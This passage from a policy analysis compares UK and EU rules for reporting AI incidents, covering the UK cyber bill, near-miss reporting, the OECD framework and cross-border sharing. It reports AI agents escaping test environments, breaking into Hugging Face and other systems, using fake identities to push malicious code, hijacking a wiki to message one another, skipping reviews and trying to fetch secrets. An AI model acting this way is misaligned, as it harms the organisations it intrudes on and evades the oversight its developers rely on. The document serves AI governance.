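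The inspection powers look wider than that purpose implies. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the government could inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The two accounts are compatible if the clause grants broad powers that ministers can use only after a particular kind of incident. Ministers would first have to know that the incident had happened, so they would depend on a report from someone else, usually the operator that suffered the disruption.

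The clause's wording raises a further difficulty because, as Miller objects, "you can't lose oversight you never had". A company that never checks on its agent could argue that it lost nothing when the agent went wrong, while a careful company that watched its agent and then lost oversight of it would plainly fall under the clause. Regulations could settle this by treating an absence of oversight as a loss of it. During the debate on 24 November, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her. That is an awkward answer four weeks after the Lords agreed the text, though ministers may have wanted the power before they knew exactly how they would use it.

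Ministers have said more about what they want the regime to achieve. In a speech that Infosecurity Magazine reported, and in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they described four aims:

- to identify serious AI incidents and have organisations report them;
- to do the same for near misses;
- to reduce the risk from AI in essential services such as hospitals and utilities, including the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight;
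- to ensure that someone can properly review a serious AI incident afterwards.

Regulations will have to supply nearly all the detail needed to turn these aims into duties, including who reports, what counts as serious, how soon and to whom. Neal Swaelens, the chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the success of a mandatory regime would depend on such definitions, including that of "frontier" AI. Alongside the Bill, the NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving agents, which the Cabinet Office expects could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Some in the security industry wanted the Bill to consider kill switches for rogue agents, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has rejected the idea of being able to switch off an AI model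 in an emergency.

### Whether the Bill covers model developers

The Bill does not name companies that build AI models among the groups it regulates. The existing regulations cover "relevant digital services", which are online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. An amendment from Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, would have added "an AI product or service" to that definition (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Its stated purpose was to find out whether the definition includes chatbots and large language models.

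A chatbot that searches the web does much of what a search engine does, and a company that sells access to a model over the internet resembles a cloud provider. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already have duties to report incidents affecting their cloud services, but an AI lab without a cloud business may have none, even if its models are just as capable.

The other route is designation as a critical supplier. As introduced, the Bill allows a regulator to designate a company that directly supplies a regulated organisation, if a failure at the supplier could cause disruption serious enough to affect the economy or daily life. Smith warns that an energy company's use of an AI model could bring the model's developer into scope. That seems possible where the developer sells to the energy company itself. It seems less likely where the model is built into another firm's software, or where the energy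 company downloaded it free of charge. In every case, the regulator would first have to designate the developer, and much of what a designated supplier must do would depend on later regulations.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the 12 October announcement contained no new power, no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she said that even incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services. The amendment a week later added a new power, but her point about victims still holds. A hospital that finds an intruder in its network sees only what happened there. The developer has the agent's logs and can check whether the same agent has been inside other networks, and often only the developer can tell that the intruder was an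 AI agent.

Smith thinks the clause goes too far. She objects that the government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving little time for scrutiny, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models because it has no general-purpose developer of its own. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures support her argument only weakly. The UK had no AI act, so such a law cannot explain its 7%, and the EU's heavier regulation could account for at most the further four points. Incident reporting is also a small part of that regulation and requires little of a company until something goes wrong.

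The government defends a narrow clause on the grounds of flexibility and cooperation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said ministers would not rely on law alone, and the Cabinet Office wants to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. Both arguments have some merit. Agents have changed so quickly that a definition written into an act in 2025 might already need amending, and ministers can revise regulations faster than Parliament can amend an act. AISI tests leading models mostly by agreement, and developers might share less if they feared prosecution.

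But testing and incident reporting give companies different incentives. A developer gains from a free expert test before release, while an incident report exposes it to embarrassment and possibly to claims for damages. Swaelens pointed out that OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal took months to be detected and disclosed. A legal duty to report could have shortened any delay between detection and disclosure, but it would not have sped up detection.

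### Should the law require near-miss reports?

Under the Bill, companies report near misses involving AI agents only voluntarily, according to Miller, the chief technology officer of HelmGuard. When HelmGuard began monitoring its own agents, it found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and bringing in unapproved outside software. One agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where Miller thinks nobody would have noticed them without monitoring. None caused an incident, so the company did not have to report them.

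Miller considers near misses the most important early warning with agents. Spencer's amendment in February partly reflected this view, since it applied to new types of failure even where someone had prevented the harm. The government has said it will look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, but has not said whether it would require them to.

Wei and Heim found that most safety-critical industries keep near-miss reporting voluntary, which supports the government's caution. The risk of too many reports also supports it. HelmGuard is only one company, and if every business reported each skipped review, the NCSC would have little time for other work.

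British law already requires some near-miss reports. Under the workplace injury rules, employers must report certain "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of a crane, even if nobody was hurt. Manufacturers of medical devices must report a malfunction that might have led to death or serious harm. The workplace rules keep the number of reports manageable by listing the events, so employers do not have to judge how bad things might have been. A similar list for AI agents could be short, covering cases where an agent leaves a test environment, uses login details that nobody gave it, or disables the software that monitors it. This would probably work better than a general duty to report anything that could have caused harm, because under a general duty each company would have to guess the threshold.

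Companies would still need a way to detect incidents. Swaelens argues that mandatory reporting has to come with proper oversight of agents while they are running. Otherwise the firms that monitor least would report the fewest incidents, and a regulator could easily conclude that they were the safest.

### Proposals for a dedicated regime

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed an AI incident system for the UK in June 2024, more than two years before the clause on agents. Shaffer Shane's paper recommended starting with the government's own use of AI in public services because this was the easiest part. Departments already publish details of some of their algorithms under a transparency standard, which the government could extend to cover incidents. Next, ministers would ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps were. Finally, the technology department would build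 a team to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. The database would first cover the most urgent gap and could eventually collect reports from every UK regulator.

The design is modest and needs no new act of Parliament at the outset. It would also have given the government the overview it lacks, by having a central team collect what the separate regulators know. Its weakness is that such a team can collect only what others have a reason to send, and model developers have no regulator to report to. The department to which the proposal was addressed no longer exists. Responsibility for the cyber bill has passed to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while AISI sits in the Cabinet Office.

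Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a three-phase legal duty for developers, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before deploying a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", an argument that the system does not threaten national security. After deployment, it would have to notify a government agency of incidents. The agency would then help to amend the developer's safety and security procedures to prevent similar incidents.

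The written case is the most useful part of this design for the UK because officials could compare incidents with it. If a developer had argued that its agent could not act outside a customer's network and the agent then did so, officials would learn that the argument was wrong, even if little damage resulted. But the regime applies after deployment, and OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so a British version would have to cover testing as well. It would also have to apply to developers whose staff and computers are mostly in the United States.

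Peers have tried to put parts of such a regime into the cyber bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments by Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI, which could have let the institute legally demand what it now requests. Lord Birt thinks the bill leaves out too much of the economy, and proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding new sectors. The government is resisting this proposal. A single regulator would make it clear where to report, but it would have to acquire the knowledge of medicine, energy and transport that the present regulators have built up over decades. Shaffer Shane's central team would provide much of the benefit at less cost.

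### The missing AI bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and the government repeated the intention in vaguer terms in the King's Speech that July. No bill has followed. Mondaq reports no progress under Burnham either, and frustration among peers. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new AI bill to address threats to human rights.

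The only bill on advanced AI itself came from a backbencher, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who proposed prohibiting superintelligence. According to Mondaq, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously harm national security, and it would let ministers monitor and restrict "precursors" to such systems. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but it does not have government support, and backbench bills rarely become law without it.

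The lack of an AI bill limits what ministers can do about reporting, however they write the regulations under the cyber bill. That bill concerns the security and operation of networks, so it could naturally cover AI agents that break into computers. It is poorly suited to a recruitment program that discriminates or a chatbot that harms a child, since the networks involved may be working perfectly. The EU AI Act would require reports of discrimination by the recruitment program from December 2027. To require reports of both kinds of failure, the UK would need either a separate AI act or changes to equality, online safety and other laws one at a time.

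## Two incidents followed through both regimes

Two cases, one real and one invented, make the gaps in both regimes easier to see. In the real case, AI agents under test broke into outside computer systems in 2026. The invented case is about a recruitment program.

### The 2026 agent breaches

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq (2026), this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet.

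European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that each company had informed them privately about its case before announcing anything, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. A few days earlier Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, had complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). Both accounts can be true, since a confidential notice to the Commission does not automatically reach members of Parliament or British authorities.

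The officials did not say whether the companies had reported under a legal duty. The most likely duty is the one in Article 55, but the officials said only that they had been informed "bilaterally", which could equally describe a voluntary briefing.

In the UK, neither company had a duty as a developer to tell anyone. It is not publicly known whether they told AISI or the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, before their announcements. According to ITPro's *Reports*, the ICO said afterwards that it was "monitoring developments closely" and regularly engaged with both companies. The ICO did not mention a breach report.

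Meanwhile, on 28 July, AISI's security team found that agents the institute was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had escaped. Its investigators found no resulting harm.

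AISI published its findings on 4 August after notifying GitHub, the platform on which the agents had acted. It also contacted others affected. AISI's *Incident Report* does not cite any legal duty to do any of this. According to Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, Anthropic said it was working with AISI to obtain more details, an unusual case of a developer seeking information from a government body. If the agent had caused serious harm in the EU, Anthropic might have had to report to the AI Office on events that only a British government body could describe.

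In another incident, in the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the incident, which became public in September. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, and two days later a Commission spokesperson said that the company had sent an incident report, but would not say when (CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew of the incident weeks before they said anything publicly. Without the date of the report, nobody outside the company and the Commission can tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

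OpenAI may also not have had to report the wiki at all. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) applies the legal definition of a serious incident and finds no death, no infrastructure failure, no evident breach of fundamental rights and little property damage. OpenAI had treated the wiki as misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in ways its developers did not intend, and Hugging Face as a security breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the wiki fits none of the Code of Practice's categories cleanly. The Code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, so misalignment that causes neither has no deadline.

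The Code mentions near misses, as Hennis points out, although the Act never does. Companies that have signed the Code must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, but they do not have to report the near misses.

### The Commission's requests and the planned investigations

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's breaches, after finding the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient. These requests were separate from its general requests of August. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed them at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the October requests, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives a full account.

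On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. Its sources said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

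Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the proceedings may not be about reporting. Such a charge would concern what the companies did before the breaches, and reporting them promptly afterwards would be no defence.

Timing could also limit any fine. The breaches took place before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August, so the companies can argue that it cannot punish them for those breaches. But they answered the October requests after it had that power, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission can also fine a provider for supplying incomplete information.

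### Whether the AI Act covers a model still in research

The proceedings would test the exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which covers research, testing and development of AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate exemption in Article 2(6) applies to AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so it would hardly cover a model that a company intends to sell.

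Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, may matter more than either. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Article 55 duty binds only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so if an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, its developer has no duty to report under that article.

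Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI advisory council, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. He thinks the law's drafters never envisaged such escapes.

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened in the Hugging Face breach. Euronews notes that Hugging Face operates globally and that the breach affected customers in the EU.

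The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The problem with the official's argument is that a company does neither when a model escapes. The Commission gave MLex (2026) a different argument, that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. The relevant definitions give this some support because they cover free supply and use for a company's own purposes. But a broad reading would leave almost nothing of the exemption, since nobody can test a model without using it internally. The Commission would have to distinguish testing a model from putting it to work, and both of the summer's breaches happened during tests.

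The exception for real-world testing does not help the Commission much either. The phrase suggests a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a test site. AISI's evaluation, which had an open internet connection, looks closer to real-world testing than OpenAI's.

The Commission's best argument probably rests on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already supplying Sol to customers in the EU in July, the exemption for work before release no longer covered that model, even if it still covered the unreleased one. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, so it could still argue that a research model caused the breach. For a breakout involving only unreleased models, Scannell's reading of the text seems better.

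Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a good reason to want the Commission to win, but it does not identify wording that a court could rely on. Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the Act, said that it would need updating if the exemption turned out to be so broad. The Commission intends to assess incidents case by case, which he called "not enough for legal certainty".

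Both companies told the Commission about the summer's breaches anyway, so the dispute matters most for a future company that might prefer not to report a breach.

The official's test depends on an effect on the EU market. If an escaped agent damaged only a hospital in Birmingham, its developer would therefore have no duty to tell the AI Office, even on the Commission's reading. Only the hospital would have to report, under British law.

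### An invented case: recruitment in Dublin and Manchester

The following case is invented. A retailer with shops in Dublin and Manchester screens job applications with a program it bought from a software company. After an update, the program rejects almost every applicant from one ethnic group in both cities. Six weeks later a recruiter in Dublin notices the pattern and tells the software company.

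If this happened today, the company would probably not have to report it to anyone in either country, since the EU's rules for recruitment systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. Suppose instead that it happens in 2028 and that the program is new enough to fall under the Act. In Dublin, the steps would be these:

1. The retailer, as the deployer, tells the software company and then the Irish market surveillance authority. The software company is now aware of the incident.
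2. The company checks whether its program caused the rejections and whether they breach obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. EU law prohibits racial discrimination in recruitment, so this should be an easier call than most.
3. The company reports to the Irish authority immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at the latest. The rejections in Manchester do not shorten this to the two days for a widespread infringement, because the UK is not a member state.
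4. The authority informs the Irish bodies that protect fundamental rights, which would presumably include the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission. It also notifies the European Commission, and it has seven days to take appropriate measures.
5. The company investigates the cause and corrects the program, keeping a copy of the faulty version as evidence.

In Manchester, nobody would have to report the same rejections. They would very likely breach the Equality Act, but no existing reporting duty covers discrimination by software that is otherwise running normally, and the cyber security bill would not add one.

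The report in Dublin would still help future applicants in Manchester, since the company would presumably repair the program for both shops. The people the program had already rejected there would not learn of the problem. Each saw only one rejection, which proves very little, and only the retailer and the software company could see the pattern. A British regulator would have to hear of it from a complainant, a journalist or the Irish authority, which might not know that anyone used the program in Manchester.

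If a recruiter in Manchester had spotted the problem first, their complaint could have led to a report in Ireland. Once the software company learned that its update was rejecting applicants in Manchester, it would have had good reason to suspect the same in Dublin, and it could hardly have claimed to be unaware for long. An EU duty to report can therefore depend on a British customer noticing a problem and telling its supplier, which the customer has no duty to do.

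### The two regimes side by side

In the table below, "the bill" is the UK's pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The EU column for the recruitment case describes the position from December 2027.

| | Agent breach, EU | Agent breach, UK | Recruitment program, EU | Recruitment program, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident or, under the Code of Practice, a serious cyber security breach; disputed for models still in testing | Disruption of an essential service, or a security breach affecting personal data | Breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | None |
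| Who reports | The model's developer | The organisation that the agent broke into, if the law covers it | The software company; the retailer must also alert it and the authority | Nobody |
| To whom | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A sector regulator or the ICO; under the bill, also the NCSC | The Irish market surveillance authority | Nobody |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; five days under the Code for a serious cyber security breach | 72 hours; under the bill, 24 hours for a first notice and 72 for a full report | 15 days | None |
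| Near misses covered | No duty to report them; companies that signed the Code must consider them in their own risk work | No; voluntary under the bill | No | No |
| Penalty for not reporting | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None for the developer; for a regulated victim, up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover under the bill | Set by Irish law | None |

A shared form would close the gaps that arise when authorities see only part of an event. It would ask which model and version was involved, whether an agent had acted without instructions, and which other countries used the same product. The software company would then mention Manchester in its Dublin report. Officials could also match a British hospital's report of an intruder with the developer's report of an escaped agent, if the law let them compare the two.

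A reporting form cannot create a legal duty to report, however. The UK would need new law to require reports from model developers, except for any that regulations under the bill's clause on AI agents might cover. It would need separate law to require reports of discrimination by software.

The EU's rules also have gaps that a form would not close. The Commission can publish guidance on how it reads the research exemption, but a court could reject that reading, so amending the Act would be a surer way to make escapes from testing reportable. Events like the wiki takeover, which cause no serious harm, fall outside the legal definition of a serious incident. The Code of Practice offers a quicker way to cover them, because it already goes further than the Act on the theft of model weights. A revised Code could add near misses, and AISI could ask the same companies for the same reports under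 its voluntary agreements. Companies that had signed neither the Code nor an agreement would not be covered.

Both regimes also depend on somebody noticing the incident. Outside researchers found the wiki, and Anthropic discovered its breaches only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its old tests. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission's panel of independent scientific advisers has raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported. Neither the EU nor the UK requires developers to search their past tests whenever a competitor discloses a breach. Such a rule would probably have brought Anthropic's cases to light even if the company had not chosen to look.

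## A common report format and the exchange of reports between authorities

The UK and the EU could start with a common report form, because an international one already exists. Exchanging completed reports would need legal permission on both sides.

### The OECD framework

In early 2025, the OECD published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which lists 29 criteria, or pieces of information, for an incident report. Perset, Aranda and Rispal began with 88 criteria, drawn from an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, a portal of product recalls and two records of AI incidents. Ten qualified because at least three of these four sources used them, and the other 19 cover details that those ten missed.

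Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it are all optional in the framework. This is a serious weakness for two governments trying to match their reports, because a British report and a French one could both satisfy the framework without showing whether they concern the same product. Optional fields make sense for a form that anyone may fill in, since a rejected job applicant cannot know which version of a program the employer used. But the framework lets the operators of a reporting system make more criteria mandatory, and the UK and the EU should start with these four.

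The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, an online record of incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident). When the framework came out, the monitor took its entries from reputable news outlets. The OECD planned to let people submit reports directly, using the framework as the form, which would also test how well the framework works. A British regulator can use a news-based monitor to learn what an Italian newspaper has reported, but not what a company has told only the Italian authorities.

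The European Commission already seeks to align with the framework and the monitor, and one of its officials co-chaired the expert group behind the framework. The UK has no form of its own for AI incidents, so it could adopt the framework without replacing anything.

### One fault, two reports

A hypothetical case illustrates how much the existing report forms differ. Suppose that in 2028 a company supplies AI software that controls the pumps of two water companies, one in Kent and one in Flanders, and that the software counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A faulty update lets dirty water into the Flemish supply, and four people are hospitalised with serious illness. In Kent the same update shuts down the pumps, leaving about 30,000 homes without water for nine hours, but nobody falls ill.

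In Belgium the software company reports the illnesses to the market surveillance authority. In England the water company reports the shutdown to its cyber regulator. The software company has no duty to report in England unless a regulator has designated it as a critical supplier.

The table lists what each report would contain alongside the OECD's criteria. The EU column follows the Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The UK column follows the NIS Regulations 2018, the cyber rules that the bill would amend.

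| Information | OECD framework | EU template | UK cyber report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Title and description (mandatory) | Description of the fault, its effects and the likely cause | Nature and impact of the incident |
| When | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Dates of the incident, its detection and the provider's awareness of it | Time and duration |
| Where | List of countries (optional) | Country of the authority receiving the report | Any likely cross-border impact |
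| Product | Name and version (optional) | Name, software version, serial and batch numbers | No set field |
| Severity | Five levels, from hazard to disaster (mandatory) | No scale | No scale, but the impact must be significant |
| Type of harm | Seven named types (mandatory) | Eight boxes, mostly following the Act's definition | Effect on the service |
| Cause | Choice of links between the AI system and the incident (mandatory) | Free text, then root causes in the final report | No set field |
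| Autonomy of the AI system | Four levels (optional) | No field | No set field |
| Reports to other authorities | No field | Which authorities, and under which law | No set field |

Descriptions and dates are easy to transfer between authorities' reports, but the seriousness of an incident is not. The EU template has no severity scale because a company should use it only for an incident that it already considers serious. Instead, the company ticks the kind of result, and the box for illness reads "harm to a person's health", without the word "serious". The template also has a box for "all other reportable incidents", although the Act recognises only four kinds of result.

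Kent's nine hours without water would probably not count as serious under the Act, since the disruption was reversible, but they could well count as significant under British cyber rules. Under the OECD framework, the person filling in the form might choose either "incident" or "serious incident". It would be better for the two sides to exchange facts that don't depend on these definitions, such as the number of people in hospital, homes without water and hours of disruption, so that each authority can apply its own threshold.

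The bill would widen the difference. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament*, the present duty covers only incidents that have an adverse effect, whereas the bill extends it to those "capable of having" one. A British report could therefore describe an intrusion that has not yet disrupted anything. The OECD would call that a hazard, but the EU template has no category for it.

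The reports' information about causes is only partly comparable. On the OECD form, the software company could choose several links between the AI and the incident, including direct cause, contributing factor, over-reliance and human error. In the EU template, it would describe the likely cause in its own words and add the root causes in its final report. The Kent water company could write "control system failure" without mentioning AI, perhaps because it did not know that the update was to blame.

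The OECD framework also has a question on whether several AI systems interacted, which the EU template lacks. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised the EU's draft guidance for overlooking this kind of incident. The Commission could address part of their criticism by copying the question, since it already says it wants to follow the OECD framework.

The software version would best connect the two reports, but only the Belgian one would be sure to include it. Even the EU template has no field for an underlying AI model. Its "model" field sits beside the catalogue and serial numbers and evidently means the product model. If the pump software ran on another company's general-purpose AI model, officials in Belgium and England could both receive reports about that same AI model and have no way of knowing it.

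The template also has a field for the estimated number of "users" affected. This more or less works for a water company's customers, but it works badly for recruitment software, where the user is the employer. A company could truthfully enter "1" after the software had rejected thousands of applicants. The OECD's optional question about the number of affected stakeholders is better.

The last row of the table suggests the easiest improvement. The EU template already has space for a company to list other authorities it has told, and the form does not restrict the list to authorities in the EU. If the British form had the same space, officials on either side would learn that a counterpart held a related report and could ask for it, without either side having to disclose anything confidential first.

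Some governments are going further and combining their forms. In France the National Assembly voted on 17 November 2026 for a bill to create a single reporting desk for the cyber security agency, the data protection authority and two financial regulators, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). The bill, which is still going through parliament, would merge reports within one country, where one parliament can change all the rules at once, whereas the UK and the EU would have to start with common fields.

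### What incident databases collect and what they miss

Existing public records of AI incidents are a poor substitute for official reports. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a case and editors review each one. Wei and Heim consider such databases a good first step, but found that they often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and while outsiders can usually show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, only the developer is likely to know why.

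Incident databases can work better when industry takes part. Wei and Heim describe an American record of dam safety incidents that combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. Engineers from government and industry wrote its guidelines for reporting incidents as they happen. Of the nine safety-critical industries Wei and Heim studied, eight had reporting systems beyond an independent database.

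It is not well established how consistently people classify AI incidents. Wei and Heim found no consensus on categories or methods of investigation. The AI Incident Database uses two classification schemes. Perset and colleagues count 70 criteria in the first, which concentrates on harm, and 18 in the second, which covers a system's goals, methods and causes of failure. A researcher counting "serious" cases under the first scheme could not simply check the total against the second.

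Before agreeing on a form, the British and EU authorities could test how consistently their officials classify incidents. They could give officials on both sides the same 30 incident descriptions, ask them to fill in the OECD's fields independently, and compare the answers. If officials agreed about the type of harm and disagreed mostly about severity, the authorities would know to work on the definition of severity. The OECD has encouraged national authorities to test the framework in practice, and a joint test would cost very little.

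Nobody knows what share of AI incidents goes unreported, but evidence from other fields suggests that it can depend a good deal on how the legal duty to report is worded. When American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting laws, companies did not report cases in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole. Car manufacturers similarly exploited unclear American rules on safety defects by denying that the faults they knew about were related to safety.

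Businesses in the UK can voluntarily report attacks with ransomware, which criminals use to lock or steal data until the victim pays. Over 300 did so through one government scheme in the past year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. The government thinks significant cases may still go unreported, and plans to require medium and large businesses to report attacks. If victims of a well-known crime often don't report it, companies are unlikely to be more willing to report an embarrassing AI failure.

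Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the main database of the US drug and device regulator. Reports from other groups can still be useful. For pesticides, the United States collects information from farm workers, poison centres, doctors and laboratories, because no single group sees all the harm. The same is true of AI, where developers, employers and the people affected each know a different part of what happened.

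Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, in which the standard contents of the mandatory report guide the other two. For the UK and the EU, this would mean a short set of common fields that each reporter completes as far as possible. A company would have to give the software version, but a member of the public could leave it blank.

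### What EU law allows authorities to share

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect, in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective enforcement of the Act, including inspections, investigations and audits;
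- public and national security interests;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Article 55 applies the same protection to what developers of the most capable models tell the AI Office.

Article 78 also allows, but does not require, the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. They may do so where the exchange is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and only if they already have a confidentiality arrangement with the country concerned that guarantees adequate protection.

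The UK does not appear to have such an arrangement with the EU for AI. The two sides signed an agreement on handling classified information alongside the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, but a company's report on faulty pump software would not normally be classified. The UK and the EU would need a separate agreement covering ordinary commercial confidentiality.

Because Article 78 refers to the member states as well as the Commission, a single country could apparently conclude an arrangement with the UK. Ireland would be an obvious candidate, since many companies sell the same products in both countries. Under such an arrangement, the Irish authority could have told a British regulator about the discriminatory recruitment program in Manchester. It would do less for general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises, so the UK would still want an arrangement with the Commission.

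Authorities can also share some information before any arrangement exists. Article 78 preserves their existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. A Belgian authority that published a warning about version 4.2 of the pump software would give its British counterpart the most urgent facts without handing over the company's report. Product safety already works partly in this way. The OECD's public recall portal holds notices from 47 jurisdictions, which any authority can read without permission.

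### The UK's gateway

The British cyber bill would change what information regulators may share at home and abroad. It would give them greater certainty about what they can pass to other UK public bodies, according to *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*, a summary by the aerospace and defence trade body ADS.

Sharing abroad has been more contentious. In June 2026 MPs voted by 246 to 162 to reject an amendment limiting it, according to Valerie Vaz MP's list of votes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The amendment would have stopped authorities from sharing information that would help a foreign country prosecute crimes committed outside the UK if the minister had determined that the country could not guarantee a fair trial. In October the government offered to restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland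 and the Five Eyes countries, Telecompaper reported.

The EEA consists of the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Under this limit, a British cyber regulator could presumably send the Kent report to Belgium if the bill's other conditions for sharing allowed it. The AI Office, however, belongs to the Commission, which is an EU institution and not an authority of any member state. If the final law refers to authorities "of" EEA countries, somebody could argue that it excludes the AI Office. On that reading, British officials could share a report with national authorities in every EU country but not with the body that supervises the most capable models. Ministers could avoid the argument by naming EU institutions expressly.

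The gateway would also cover only information that authorities hold under the cyber rules. It would not help the equality regulator send Ireland a complaint about recruitment software, or determine what AISI can share. That probably depends largely on AISI's voluntary agreements with developers. When the government next renews those agreements, it could ask for permission to exchange reports with the AI Office.

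Including the Five Eyes creates a difficulty for the EU. If Belgium sent its report on the pump software to a British regulator, the regulator might be free under British law to pass it to the United States or Australia. The software company's trade secrets could then reach a country with which the EU had no confidentiality arrangement. The EU would have good reason to insist that British authorities ask the original authority before passing on a report. The UK would want the same promise, since a report it sent to one EU authority could otherwise reach 26 other countries.

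### Removing what cannot travel

An authority that cannot send a whole report may still be able to send part of it. The Belgian report on the pump software would contain several kinds of sensitive material, and there are workable ways to handle most of them.

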